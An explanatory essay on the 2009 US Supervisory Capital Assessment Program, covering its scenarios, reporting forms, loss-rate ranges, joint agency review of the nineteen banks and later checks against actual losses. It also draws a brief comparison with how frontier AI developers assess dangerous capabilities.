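# The 2009 US bank stress tests and what they offer AI capability assessments

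## Why regulators tested nineteen banks together in 2009

The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP) was a stress test of the nineteen largest bank holding companies in the United States. Three federal agencies ran it between February and May 2009, during the financial crisis. A bank holding company, called a "bank" from here on, is a company that owns one or more banks. In a stress test, examiners estimate how much a bank would lose in a bad recession and whether it could absorb the loss. Banks had run such tests on themselves for years. In 2009 the agencies gave all nineteen the same assumed recession, collected comparable figures, corrected them, published a result for each bank and told ten of the banks to add capital. AI developers now have a similar problem, since several of them measure much the same dangers, each in its own way.

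### What capital does, and why investors stopped trusting the figures

A bank funds its loans mostly with deposits and borrowing. The rest of the money belongs to the bank's owners and is called its capital. Suppose a bank has lent $100, using $92 from depositors and lenders and $8 of capital. If $3 of the loans go bad, the bank still has $5 of capital and depositors lose nothing, but if $10 go bad, it can no longer repay everyone. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, explained the method of the test in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The paper describes capital's traditional role as absorbing unexpected losses, which protects depositors and other creditors.

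Some kinds of capital do this better than others. The regulators' core measure, Tier 1 capital, includes both common stock and some kinds of preferred stock, whose holders are paid before common shareholders. Tier 1 common capital is Tier 1 capital minus the preferred stock and a few similar items. It takes losses first, and a bank under strain can save cash by cutting the dividend on it. Regulators express both amounts as a share of risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan for more than a safe bond.

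The difference between the two measures could be large. Ross, Rhee and Metrick, in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises*, reproduce figures showing that at the end of 2008 Bank of America had Tier 1 capital of $173.2 billion, or 10.6 percent of risk-weighted assets, but Tier 1 common capital of $74.5 billion, or 4.6 percent. Regulators considered a bank well capitalised if its Tier 1 ratio was at least 6 percent, which Bank of America easily exceeded. The Treasury's earlier rescue money did little to raise Tier 1 common capital, because the Treasury had taken preferred stock in return.

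At the end of 2008, all nineteen banks held more capital than the law required, with about $835 billion of Tier 1 capital between them, but investors were not reassured. The average share price of the eighteen publicly traded banks was about 75 percent lower at the start of March 2009 than in October 2007, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

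Part of the problem was how banks account for loans. A bank that plans to hold a loan until it is repaid records it at cost, less a reserve for expected losses. It raises the reserve when repayment becomes doubtful, but does not mark the loan down merely because its market price has fallen. The Federal Reserve reasonably defended this practice on the grounds that banks have stable deposits and know their borrowers, and that in a panic a price may be low only because nobody is buying. But the accounts available to investors in February 2009 mostly showed losses that banks had already acknowledged. A bank's further losses if unemployment kept rising would depend on details such as the year of each mortgage, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house and the borrower's credit record. Tarullo (2010), in *Lessons from the Crisis Stress Tests*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve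 governor, called loan portfolios "inherently difficult to value" without a great deal of such information.

The first losses of the crisis had come from subprime mortgages and some complicated credit products. By early 2009, investors were also worrying about ordinary mortgages, credit cards, car loans, commercial property and corporate bankruptcies, according to *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Bernanke, 2009), a speech Bernanke gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve four days after the stress test results came out. The nineteen banks and the firms they had bought had already lost about $400 billion in the six quarters to the end of 2008, and outsiders could not tell how much more they would lose.

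According to Bernanke, investors expected high losses and were also unusually uncertain about any estimate of them. A stress test can reduce that uncertainty if people believe the results, but it doesn't change the losses, which depend on whether borrowers repay their loans.

*Macroprudential Supervision of Financial Institutions* (Hirtle, Schuermann and Stiroh, 2009), by three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the main reason the agencies tested all the large banks at once. Banks that had lost money, or feared they would, lent less. This hurt the economy, so more borrowers defaulted and the banks became even more reluctant to lend. Any one bank could sensibly protect its capital ratio by cutting back on loans, but if all of them did it, the recession would be deeper and their remaining loans would be worse. Microprudential supervision, which looks only at the soundness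 of each firm, can miss this. The three economists wanted it joined to a macroprudential view, which considers the banks' effect on the whole economy. The agencies therefore asked whether the banks had enough capital to keep lending through a bad recession, so a bank could not pass by shrinking.

Regulators could not rely on the banks' own stress tests. The Federal Reserve had required these tests since 1998, but GAO learned from interviews with bank officials after the 2009 exercise that many banks had tested one portfolio at a time rather than the whole firm. At one bank, the finance and risk teams had run separate tests without talking to each other. Examiners could choose whether to review the tests, and banks had to report the results only if the Federal Reserve asked. Each bank also used its own assumptions, which would have needed to be reconciled before the nineteen banks' results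 could be compared.

### Three agencies and their confidential files

No single supervisor had the whole picture either. In January 2009 GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2009) described American financial oversight as a "fragmented and complex arrangement", with the work spread over almost a dozen federal agencies as well as the states. For the large banks, three agencies mattered most:

- The Federal Reserve supervised the holding companies, and also those state-chartered banks that had joined the Federal Reserve System.
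- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) regulated national banks, which hold a federal charter. These were often the largest banks inside a holding company.
- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured deposits, the task for which Congress created it in 1933 after a wave of bank failures. It also supervised state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System.

*Who Regulates Whom*, a guide for Congress (Jickling and Murphy, 2009), lists deposit insurance and adequate capital as the two traditional components of American bank regulation. The insurer has an interest in capital because it pays when a bank's capital runs out.

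One banking group could easily answer to more than one of the three regulators. The Federal Reserve supervised the parent of the car-finance company GMAC, while the FDIC was the main federal regulator of its retail bank. GAO collected examples of the friction this kind of overlap caused. In 2007 a bank complained that the Federal Reserve and the OCC had given it conflicting answers on an important policy question, and that it had to do some work twice because the Federal Reserve gathered information without coordinating with the OCC. Poor coordination continued after the 2009 exercise, when the Federal Reserve did not involve the OCC or the FDIC in lowering the amount of capital GMAC had to raise, although both had helped set the original figure.

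Bank examiners normally kept their results confidential, partly for fear that bad news about one bank would set off a run on it. So the people with the best information about the loans could not share it with the people who were refusing to fund the banks. Ordinary examinations also concentrated on one firm, and often on one line of business within it, so examiners had little basis for judging whether a bank's loss estimate was more optimistic than its competitors' estimates.

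The remedy in 2009 was data pooling, in which one body collects the same measurements from several organisations to compare them and add them up. The banks gave their detailed data to the agencies but not to each other. At the end, the agencies broke with normal practice by publishing a summary for each bank.

### The timetable

On 10 February 2009 the Treasury announced a Financial Stability Plan, and in a joint statement the Treasury and the three agencies committed to a stress test. According to GAO's chronology, the Treasury made another announcement on 23 February, this time about the test of the nineteen banks. Work began on 25 February. That day's joint notice, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies to Begin Forward-Looking Economic Assessments* (2009), also names a fourth agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, but the method paper lists only the other three as participants.

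| Date in 2009 | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 February | The Treasury and the agencies announce the test |
| 25 February | The agencies start work; the Treasury publishes the terms on which it will supply capital |
| Early March | The banks submit their estimates of losses and revenues |
| 24 April | The Federal Reserve publishes the method |
| 7 May | The agencies publish the results, bank by bank |
| 8 June | The ten banks that need more capital submit their plans for raising it |
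| 9 November | Deadline for having the capital in place |

The Treasury's terms of 25 February created a backstop, meaning help promised in advance to a firm that cannot fix the shortfall a test finds. Any of the nineteen banks that failed to raise capital from investors could get it from the government. The agencies had therefore decided what would happen to a bank that did badly before they saw any figures.

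The tests took seventy-one days from the start of work to the results, which was fast for an examination of this size but a long time to leave investors uncertain. Some officials GAO interviewed thought that announcing the tests almost three months before any results may have made the uncertainty worse. Share prices are consistent with this but do not prove it. Between the first trading days of February and March, the tested banks lost about a fifth of their remaining market value on average, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies in all industries, lost about 15 percent.

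### The choice of the nineteen

Every domestic bank holding company with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2008 had to take part in the tests, and no other companies did. The agencies took the asset figures from a standard report that the companies already filed with the Federal Reserve, which left little room for dispute. "Domestic" meant American-owned, so the tests excluded the US businesses of foreign banks.

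The nineteen were American Express, Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, BB&T, Capital One, Citigroup, Fifth Third, GMAC, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, KeyCorp, MetLife, Morgan Stanley, PNC, Regions, State Street, SunTrust, U.S. Bancorp and Wells Fargo. Together they held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system and more than half of the loans, so supervisors who were short of time could cover most of the system with nineteen examinations.

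Several of the nineteen firms would not have been included a year earlier, because they were not yet bank holding companies. The investment banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley received approval to become bank holding companies on 22 September 2008. American Express followed on 10 November and GMAC on 24 December, one week before the date the agencies used to measure firms' size. Hirtle and colleagues point out that an earlier test would therefore have covered less of the financial system. The breadth of the exercise was to some extent a by-product of the crisis, which had brought these firms under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

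The same three economists later found the size rule too crude. They wrote that it was easy to apply and explain but ignored what a company did. A smaller firm might have a large share of a concentrated market, or run payment and settlement services that other banks relied on, and its failure could do damage out of proportion to its assets. Including such firms would also have given some of the nineteen more peers for comparison. The criticism is mild, since Hirtle and colleagues concede that size and importance probably overlap a good deal, and they name no firm that the agencies ought to have added. But any threshold that regulators choose because it is easy to measure has the same weakness, since it can miss firms that are dangerous for reasons it doesn't measure.

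### The question for AI assessments

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They carry out capability assessments, which test what an AI system can do. The assessments discussed here mostly cover abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The score depends on the testers as well as the model, because they have to draw the ability out with good prompts, suitable tools, repeated attempts and enough computing power. This is called elicitation. Testers also need a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during the test. A model that fails a hacking task in one attempt with no tools may complete it in fifty attempts with a good harness, so a low score can result from either a weak model or a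 weak test.

Several developers measure similar dangerous abilities, but with their own tasks, harnesses and budgets, so an outsider comparing two of their models is much like an investor comparing two banks' accounts in February 2009. The comparison is imperfect because dangerous abilities have no agreed unit, whereas bank losses are measured in dollars and the nineteen banks already followed common capital rules and filed a common report. The 2009 method combined shared assumptions and forms, joint teams of examiners, a rule for what followed a bad result, and publication of each firm's figures. It may still help with AI assessments, or it may have worked only because regulators had legal access to the banks' books and the Treasury was ready to pay.

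## Common scenarios and reporting forms

Each of the nineteen banks received the same two scenarios for the US economy in 2009 and 2010, blank tables to fill in, and a list of loss rates to use as a guide. Each bank had to submit its estimates with documents explaining its methods and main assumptions.

### The two scenarios

Both scenarios gave only three figures for each year: growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the unemployment rate and the change in house prices. The baseline scenario followed what forecasters expected in February 2009. For growth and unemployment, the agencies averaged three published surveys of professional forecasters. For house prices, they used a survey question and futures contracts, whose prices reflect the index level traders expect at a later date. The more adverse scenario was a longer and deeper recession, and it alone determined how much capital a bank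 needed.

| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | More adverse, 2009 | More adverse, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, after inflation | -2.0% | +2.1% | -3.3% | +0.5% |
| Unemployment, average for the year | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| House prices in ten large cities, change over the year | -14% | -4% | -22% | -7% |

Over the two years together, house prices fall by about 17 percent in the baseline and 27 percent in the more adverse scenario.

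The Federal Reserve wanted conditions that were "severe but plausible" and said they were not a worst case. It gave three estimates of how unlikely they were. Past errors in one of the three surveys, whose record went back to the late 1970s, implied a roughly 10 percent chance that unemployment would average 10.3 percent or more in 2010. The uncertainty that forecasters reported in early 2009 implied a roughly 15 percent chance that growth would be at least as low, and unemployment at least as high, as in the scenario. Yearly swings in house prices since 1900 suggested a chance of about 10 percent for the scenario's house prices.

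Tarullo described the 10 to 15 percent chance as applying to each variable, though people often cite it as the chance of the whole scenario. The agencies published no figure for the chance of all three variables going that badly at once. That chance can't be higher than the smallest of the separate chances, and how much lower it is depends on how closely the three move together.

The odds were also out of date by the time the public saw them. The agencies set the scenarios in February and published them on 24 April. By then, forecasters had raised their average prediction for unemployment in 2010 from 8.8 to 9.3 percent, so the "more adverse" rate of 10.3 percent was only one point above their forecast. The Federal Reserve acknowledged this but kept the scenario, pointing out that the outlook for house prices, on which a large share of the losses depended, had hardly changed.

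### What the banks filled in

The Federal Reserve's forms consisted of three tables, and each bank completed all of them twice, once for each scenario.

The first table covered losses. It had twelve lines for loans, and on each the bank entered the amount outstanding at the end of 2008, its expected losses in 2009 and in 2010, and their total. Five lines covered mortgages. The table split first mortgages into prime loans, to borrowers with good credit records; subprime loans, to borrowers with poor ones; and Alt-A loans, which fall between the two and often lack full proof of income. It split second mortgages, which give the lender a claim on the house only after the first mortgage has been repaid, into loans of a fixed amount and credit lines. Three lines covered commercial property (construction, apartment buildings and everything else). The other four covered business loans, credit cards,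 other consumer loans and other loans.

Below the loans, the form had lines for securities held as investments, the trading account and commitments. Commitments matter because a company with an unused credit line is more likely to draw on it in a recession, so a bank may lose money on loans it hasn't yet made. Banks also had to count assets they had moved off their balance sheets but might have to take back. According to the banks' own information, an accounting change due in January 2010 could return about $900 billion of these assets to their balance sheets.

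The second table covered the resources a bank could use to absorb losses before touching its capital. The main one was pre-provision net revenue, which is interest earned minus interest paid, plus fees and other income, minus running costs, before subtracting loan losses. The other was the loan-loss reserve. In the New York Fed's summary, releasing reserves adds to a bank's resources and building reserves uses them. For example, if a bank starts with a $10 billion reserve and needs only $8 billion at the end, it can use $2 billion to absorb losses. If it needs $13 billion at the end, it has to take $3 billion from its revenue. The reserve at the end of 2010 had to cover the losses expected in 2011, so the two-year test partly covered a third year.

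In the third table, the bank projected its Tier 1 capital, common equity and risk-weighted assets to the end of 2009 and of 2010.

A note under the first table required banks to add any position, business or risk that was missing from the form and would materially affect their losses. A single form for nineteen firms, including a life insurer, a car lender and two former investment banks, was bound to miss something important at one of them. The note addressed this only to the extent that banks recognised their own unusual risks and were willing to report them.

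Two further rules made the answers comparable. All banks started from their balance sheets on 31 December 2008, adjusted for any significant mergers or sales completed since. They also all counted loan losses as the money borrowers would fail to repay, excluding any fall in a loan's market price. Most of the categories matched those in the standard report that banks already filed, so supervisors could check the new figures against old ones.

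### The indicative loss rates

Even with a common scenario and a common form, two banks could disagree about how many borrowers would default if unemployment reached 10 percent. The agencies therefore sent out indicative loss rates, a range of two-year losses for each type of loan in each scenario. These are the ranges that the Federal Reserve published with the results:

| Loan type | Baseline | More adverse |
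|---|---|---|
| First mortgages, all | 5–6% | 7–8.5% |
| – prime | 1.5–2.5% | 3–4% |
| – Alt-A | 7.5–9.5% | 9.5–13% |
| – subprime | 15–20% | 21–28% |
| Second mortgages, fixed loans | 18–20% | 22–25% |
| Second mortgages, credit lines | 6–8% | 8–11% |
| Business loans | 3–4% | 5–8% |
| Commercial property, construction | 8–12% | 15–18% |
| Commercial property, apartment buildings | 3.5–6.5% | 10–11% |
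| Commercial property, other | 4–5% | 7–9% |
| Credit cards | 12–17% | 18–20% |
| Other consumer loans | 4–6% | 8–12% |
| Other loans | 2–4% | 4–10% |

The agencies built the ranges from their own estimates, which they made using several methods, some of them new. For most loans, they could relate past losses at large banks to unemployment and other economic variables. For mortgages, they relied more on models of individual loans, because the recent sharp fall in house prices made past losses a poor guide.

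A bank needed strong evidence to submit a loss rate outside the range, especially one below the minimum. In the more adverse scenario, it also needed strong evidence to project much more revenue than it had earned in 2008, unless it could document one-off events that had reduced its 2008 figure. Banks therefore had to do more to justify optimistic projections than pessimistic ones.

An example shows why the form split first mortgages into three. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of them, of which $70 billion are prime, $20 billion Alt-A and $10 billion subprime. Under the more adverse ranges, it loses:

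- $2.1 to $2.8 billion on the prime loans,
- $1.9 to $2.6 billion on the Alt-A loans,
- $2.1 to $2.8 billion on the subprime loans.

The total is $6.1 to $8.2 billion, and a third of it comes from the subprime loans, which are only a tenth of the portfolio. A second bank also has $100 billion of first mortgages, but $90 billion are prime loans and $5 billion are in each of the other two types. It loses about $4.2 to $5.7 billion. If the form had had a single line for first mortgages, with the overall range of 7 to 8.5 percent, both banks would have started from losses of $7 to $8.5 billion, at least 50 percent more than the second bank's losses when calculated by loan type.

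Three mortgage types are still broad categories, so supervisors also asked for details of the loans within each type and used them to correct the banks' figures. Some of their final estimates for the nineteen banks combined fell outside the ranges. They put losses at 8.8 percent on first mortgages and 22.5 percent on credit cards, both above the range, and at 8.5 percent on commercial property, just below its overall range of 9 to 12 percent.

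Some banks nevertheless told GAO that the Federal Reserve had tried hard to keep their loss rates in line with the indicative rates. Several also complained that it had not fully explained how it estimated losses, while expecting them to document every assumption they made. Some said that without knowing the method, they could not efficiently supply the information examiners needed. The complaint seems fair, although a bank that knew the exact formula could have tailored its answers to it.

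### A separate shock for the largest trading books

Annual figures for GDP, unemployment and house prices are of little use for valuing a trading book, the securities and other contracts that a firm holds to buy and sell. Firms record these holdings at market prices, so a fall in prices can cause losses overnight even if no borrower defaults. The agencies therefore gave an additional test to the five of the nineteen firms that had trading assets of more than $100 billion: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley.

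The five firms started from the positions they held at the close of business on 20 February 2009. They assumed that interest rates, share prices, exchange rates and other market variables would all change at once by as much as they had changed between 30 June and 31 December 2008, a period that included the failure of Lehman Brothers. For example, if a type of bond had lost a fifth of its value in those six months, the firms assumed it would immediately lose another fifth. They also had to estimate what they would lose if their trading partners defaulted or became more likely to default. In the baseline scenario, they assumed no further trading losses.

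Because they used actual price changes, the agencies did not have to invent thousands of consistent market prices within a few weeks, and nobody could call the shock impossible. But it tested firms only against a repeat of the last crisis, so a firm that had since moved into assets that held up well in 2008 would have looked safe. To show what the calculation had missed, each firm listed the positions it had included and those it had left out, and attached the latest results of its own routine stress tests. Losses from trading and trading partners came to $99.3 billion, all at these five firms, or about a sixth of the final loss estimate. The other fourteen firms did not have to assume such a shock.

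### What the forms left out

The scenarios did not specify interest rates, although a large part of a bank's revenue is the difference between the rates it earns and the rates it pays. Two similar banks could therefore project different revenues for the same recession because they expected different interest rates. Supervisors compared each bank's rate assumptions with those in its internal planning papers, which would reveal a bank that had chosen convenient rates for the test but would not make the banks' assumptions agree with one another. The scenarios also omitted share prices, and supervisors later had to change some banks' assumptions about them.

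Some banks told GAO that their own tests included other variables, such as disability claims, consumer confidence or a long period of inflation without growth. GAO described the common assumptions as generally "one-size-fits-all". This is partly because the results had to be comparable across firms, and each variable added to suit one firm lengthens the scenario for the other eighteen.

Liquidity was a more serious omission. A bank with plenty of capital can still fail if its lenders withdraw their money faster than it can sell assets, and the forms had no line for this risk. GAO cited the failures of IndyMac, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns as examples of this danger. One of the nineteen banks later developed several severe liquidity scenarios because it had seen that liquidity could deteriorate faster than capital. The omission was easier to defend in early 2009 than it would be in normal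 times, because the FDIC was already guaranteeing more of the banks' debts and the Federal Reserve was lending to them through several emergency programmes.

The tests covered two years, plus a reserve for the third, as a compromise. That period would probably catch most of the remaining losses on the badly underwritten loans of 2006 and 2007, and anything longer would have been guesswork. But an analyst at Deutsche Bank testified that he expected defaults on commercial property loans to rise after 2010. His testimony worried the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had set up to monitor the bank rescue and which reported on the tests in *Stress Testing and Shoring Up Bank Capital* (2009). Two outside experts whom the panel hired, Eric Talley and Johan Walden, also questioned the quality of the data that banks had reported about themselves.

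According to Tarullo, many of the banks could not quickly and consistently add up their own exposures across products, business lines, subsidiaries and countries. If a bank keeps its credit lines in four computer systems with different definitions, the total losses it reports on them will be partly a guess. Tarullo concluded that even a sophisticated model does little good when a bank's information systems miss some of its exposures. Bank officials told GAO that collecting and aggregating the data was among their hardest and slowest tasks, though most of them found the requests clear. At banks in the middle of a merger, the deadline forced the staff of both firms to work together and sped up the joining of their financial systems.

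The regulators' own data had gaps too. GAO reported deficiencies in the standard report that banks filed and said the Federal Reserve could collect better data in several areas, including unusual types of mortgages and exposures to individual trading partners, countries, currencies and commodities. So before February 2009, neither the banks nor the regulators had some of the detail the test required in usable form, and the regulators made more of this data collection permanent only afterwards.

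### Whether the scenario was too mild

Critics attacked the more adverse scenario as too mild almost as soon as the agencies published it. Unemployment had reached 9.4 percent by May 2009. The Congressional Oversight Panel calculated in June that if the rate kept rising, the average for the year would probably exceed the scenario's 8.9 percent, and it recommended repeating the tests if that happened. Others thought the scenario's severity was about right. *Bank Capital and the Stress Tests* (Elliott 2009), written at the Brookings Institution before the banks had reported any results, supported a uniform test against a considerably worse recession than expected and argued that still more extreme conditions would not help.

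The panel was right about unemployment. The official average was 9.3 percent in 2009, worse than in the scenario, and 9.6 percent in 2010, better than the scenario's 10.3 percent. Over the two years, actual unemployment came very close to the scenario, which was supposed to be unlikely.

The record on GDP is more confusing. In March 2010 Tarullo repeated the critics' point that growth in 2009 had been weaker than in the more adverse scenario, but six months later GAO wrote that GDP had done better than assumed. GAO was right. Official data now show that GDP fell by roughly 2.5 percent in 2009, compared with 3.3 percent in the scenario, and grew by more than 2.5 percent in 2010, compared with 0.5 percent. The mistake could arise from comparing two different measures of growth, as GAO's own chart appears to do. For the first quarter of 2009, it shows actual growth of -6.4 percent, apparently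 a quarterly change expressed as an annual rate, and scenario growth of -2.1 percent, apparently a change from a year earlier. Compounding the chart's four actual quarters leaves GDP at the end of 2009 almost exactly where it was at the end of 2008.

House prices differed most from the scenario. In the ten cities, they fell by about 2 percent during 2009, compared with 22 percent in the scenario.

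GAO then compared the banks' actual losses in 2009 with half of the supervisors' two-year estimate:

| Loans | Half of the two-year estimate ($bn) | Actual losses in 2009 ($bn) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 51.2 | 19.2 | -62% |
| Second mortgages | 41.6 | 26.1 | -37% |
| Business loans | 30.1 | 21.2 | -29% |
| Commercial property | 26.5 | 13.5 | -49% |
| Credit cards | 41.2 | 31.6 | -23% |
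| Other | 38.9 | 29.5 | -24% |
| All loans | 229.4 | 141.2 | -38% |

The pattern fits what happened in the economy. Losses on loans secured by property were furthest below the estimates, and losses on credit cards, which depend more on whether people have jobs, were closest to them. The nineteen banks lost 10.1 percent of their credit card loans in 2009, slightly above the 9 to 10 percent that is half the indicative range.

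Halving a two-year estimate is crude, as GAO admitted, because losses rarely arrive evenly. Unemployment in the scenario was still rising in late 2010, so supervisors may well have expected the second year to be worse. Some losses may also only have been delayed, since the share of first mortgages at the tested banks on which borrowers were seriously behind rose from 7.1 to 14.9 percent during 2009. But to reach the full estimate, the banks would have had to lose about $318 billion on loans in 2010, more than twice as much as in 2009. The OCC (2010) made the same halfway comparison and argued that it became more reliable with each month in which losses did not accelerate. GAO also cited International Monetary Fund estimates that two-year loan losses at all American commercial banks reached 5.7 percent in 2009 and 7.7 percent in 2010, compared with the 9.1 percent that the stress test had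 assumed for the nineteen banks it covered.

That rate is the best response to critics who called the test mild. It was higher than the rate in any two-year period since 1921, including the worst years of the Depression, when losses reached about 8.8 percent. GAO noted that it did not match the economic assumptions, since a depression would mean something like 25 percent unemployment and the scenario had about 10 percent. Some banks told GAO that the loss rates fit a worse economy than the one in the scenario, and nearly all agreed that the loss rates were the better measure of the test's severity. The critics had looked at the unemployment figure because it was easy to check, but a bank's capital requirement depended on its losses. Supervisors were strict in other ways too. For example, they generally did not let banks assume that they would cut costs as revenue fell, although some bank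 officials said they would probably do so in such a recession, including through layoffs.

Low losses in 2009 do not show that the loss rates were accurate. The rates were estimates of what would happen if house prices fell by more than a quarter, and prices did not fall that far. The trading shock is an even clearer example of a scenario that did not occur. Half of the two-year estimate was a loss of $49.7 billion, but the five firms reported trading gains of $56.9 billion in 2009 as markets recovered, although that figure includes some income from serving customers. Only the forecast of revenue and reserves came close. Half of the two-year estimate was $181.5 billion, and the resources in 2009 were $188.4 billion.

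The totals also obscure large errors in the estimates for individual banks. In 2009 alone, GMAC lost more on first mortgages, second mortgages and commercial property than supervisors had estimated for both years. On first mortgages, it lost $2.4 billion against a two-year estimate of $2 billion, partly because it had chosen to recognise future losses early. Bank of New York Mellon lost $5.4 billion on its securities, compared with an estimate of $4.2 billion for the full two years.

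## How joint agency teams checked the banks' figures

The banks submitted their completed forms in early March 2009, and the agencies had until late April to assess how reliable they were. More than 150 people worked on the review, about eight per bank. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that most of the nineteen banks had initially concluded they would not need more capital, but the review found that ten of the nineteen did. Corrections to the banks' loss estimates may explain only part of that change, because the supervisors also decided how much capital was enough. The Federal Reserve's method paper of 24 April still did not specify a required ratio.

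### One team for each kind of item

Most of the reviewers examined one item, such as losses on consumer loans, at all nineteen banks, an approach supervisors call horizontal review. Separate teams covered consumer loans, business and commercial property loans, investment securities, trading assets, losses from trading partners, revenue, and reserves. A reviewer who had read all nineteen forecasts of credit card losses could see which bank expected its customers to behave differently from other banks' customers, and ask it why.

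Examiners had already used horizontal examinations between 2006 and 2008 and found that banks' own stress tests were too mild, but GAO concluded that regulators had not pushed the banks hard enough to fix this. Traditional horizontal examinations looked at a single business line or type of risk, but in 2009 the teams covered nearly everything a bank owned, and regulators used their figures directly to set a capital requirement.

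A team that compares one item across nineteen banks can overlook what is peculiar to one of them. Other teams therefore specialised in particular banks, and the examiners who normally worked inside each bank passed on what they knew about its lending and risk management. In *The Stress Test Program One Year Later*, a speech he gave as head of the OCC, Dugan (2010) argued that supervisors could not run an effective stress test from a distance. He acknowledged that this view was unsurprising from the OCC, which keeps teams of examiners at the largest banks every day. But the design of the forms supports his view, because supervisors relied on each bank to report any large risk that the standard lines had missed, and an examiner inside the bank was well placed to notice an omission.

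Specialists in accounting, regulatory capital and economic modelling advised all the teams. One accounting question concerned loans that banks had acquired in recent mergers. Suppose a bank took over a failing lender's mortgages, on which borrowers owed $100 billion, and recorded them at $80 billion because it expected many defaults. If supervisors projected losses of $25 billion on these loans and subtracted the full amount from the bank's capital, they would count the first $20 billion twice. They therefore projected losses on the whole amount owed and then subtracted the $20 billion discount, which leaves $5 billion in this example. The tested banks' discounts totalled more than $90 billion, about a fifth of the loan losses in the final estimate, although supervisors reduced projected losses by less than the full discount.

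### Three estimates of the same loss

The reviewers did not start from the bank's figure and look for mistakes in it. Hirtle and colleagues describe three separate sources for the final loss estimates:

- Economists at the agencies estimated losses for the whole industry in each scenario.
- Supervisors ran their own models on detailed data about each bank's loans.
- Each bank made its own estimate with its own data and models.

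The statistical argument for combining several forecasts is that their average usually does better than any one of them. The advantage tends to be greatest when past relationships between variables may no longer hold, as might have been the case in 2009.

The estimates also helped catch different mistakes. Any one bank can plausibly claim that its borrowers are safer than average, but nineteen banks holding more than half of the country's loans cannot all be right. If the banks' estimates add up to much less than the economists' figure, some are probably too optimistic. The supervisors' models could then help identify which ones, because they treated similar loans the same way at every bank. Hirtle and colleagues add that the supervisors' own figures gave them leverage when they discussed the results with the banks.

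According to Tarullo, examiners first questioned bank managers in detail, and the banks changed many of their figures as a result. Supervisors then used their judgement to adjust the figures further, drawing on the banks' own calculations of how much their losses would change under different assumptions and on comparisons between banks. Next, they ran common models on data that all the banks had supplied in the same format. Finally, they combined all of this into one set of estimates for each bank.

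The agencies published no formula for this last step. Suppose a bank expects to lose 5 percent of its business loans, the supervisors' model gives 7.5 percent, and the industry range is 5 to 8 percent. Both figures are within the range, so the team has to find out why they differ. If the bank's model leaves out companies likely to draw on unused credit lines, the higher figure is more believable. If the bank holds good collateral that the supervisors' model leaves out, actual losses may be closer to 5 percent. Two competent teams could settle on different numbers. Tarullo warned against becoming "a slave to any one model" and thought the exercise succeeded because it combined data with judgement.

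However, the three estimates were not fully independent. The banks received the agencies' indicative loss rates before they prepared their own figures, and the supervisors' models used much of the data that the banks had submitted. If a bank's computer systems had missed some of its loans, the supervisors' model of that bank could easily have missed them too. Combining the estimates would not have corrected that error, because combining forecasts only reduces errors that differ between them.

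### How the teams checked mortgages

Mortgages show the process most clearly, because the supervisors asked for especially detailed data. They worked in four steps:

1. The consumer loan team gave every bank the same template. It asked for the type of each group of loans, the size of the loans relative to the value of the houses, the borrowers' credit scores, the location, how fully borrowers had documented their income, and the year of the loans.
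2. The team studied each bank's methods and compared them with those of similar banks. It brought the banks' assumptions about early repayment and new lending roughly into line with each other.
3. It applied common loss models to each bank's loans. The Federal Reserve had data from across the industry for this purpose, including a database of most American mortgages that lenders had packaged into securities.
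4. Where a bank's estimate did not fit the characteristics of its loans, the team adjusted the estimate.

The team found that credit score, loan size relative to house value, year, type of loan and location were all strong predictors of default. Loan size affects both the chance of default and the bank's loss. In the more adverse scenario, two houses that were each worth $200,000 at the end of 2008 are worth about $145,000 two years later. If one owner owes $190,000 and defaults, the bank loses about $45,000 before the costs of selling the house. If the other owes $120,000 and defaults, selling the house can repay the whole loan. That owner is also less likely to default, because selling the house would clear the debt. Two banks could therefore hold the same amount of prime mortgages and have very different losses.

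In the results the Federal Reserve published in May, loss rates on first mortgages ranged from 3.4 percent at one bank to nearly 12 percent at another. If supervisors had applied the nineteen banks' combined rate of 8.8 percent to every bank, the industry total could have been correct while the capital went to the wrong banks. A bank with $50 billion of mortgages and a true loss rate of 3.4 percent would have had to plan for losses of $4.4 billion instead of $1.7 billion. A bank with the same amount of mortgages and a loss rate of 12 percent would also have planned for $4.4 billion, when it needed to plan for $6 billion.

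Supervisors could have produced a wide spread and still put the banks in the wrong order. GAO's comparison of the estimates with actual losses in 2009 is a partial check. Only GMAC and SunTrust had first-mortgage losses that year above half of their two-year estimates. But house prices fell so much less than in the scenario that most estimates would have looked high even if the ranking had been poor.

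### How the team checked securities

Investment securities were harder to group because each has its own terms. Most of the banks' securities were fairly safe, such as US government bonds and highly rated municipal bonds. About 15 percent were bonds backed by home or commercial mortgages, with no government agency guarantee. The team concentrated on securities from private issuers and examined more than 100,000 individual securities to estimate losses. It could do this in a few weeks because the banks entered their holdings and market values into a computer system, which let supervisors apply price shocks to all the holdings.

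A mortgage bond pays its holders out of a pool of mortgages. Often, junior bonds absorb the pool's first losses and so protect the senior bonds. Suppose the junior bonds can absorb losses of up to 10 percent of the pool. The team first estimated losses on the mortgages in the pool, using rates consistent with those for mortgages that banks had kept. If it estimated losses of 8 percent, the junior bonds would cover them, and the team left the senior bond's value unchanged. If it estimated 12 percent, some losses would reach the senior bond, and the team reduced that bond to its market value. If the bank had recorded the bond at $100 million and its market value was $60 million, the team counted a loss of $40 million, even though the bond's holders could expect to miss only about $2 million of repayments.

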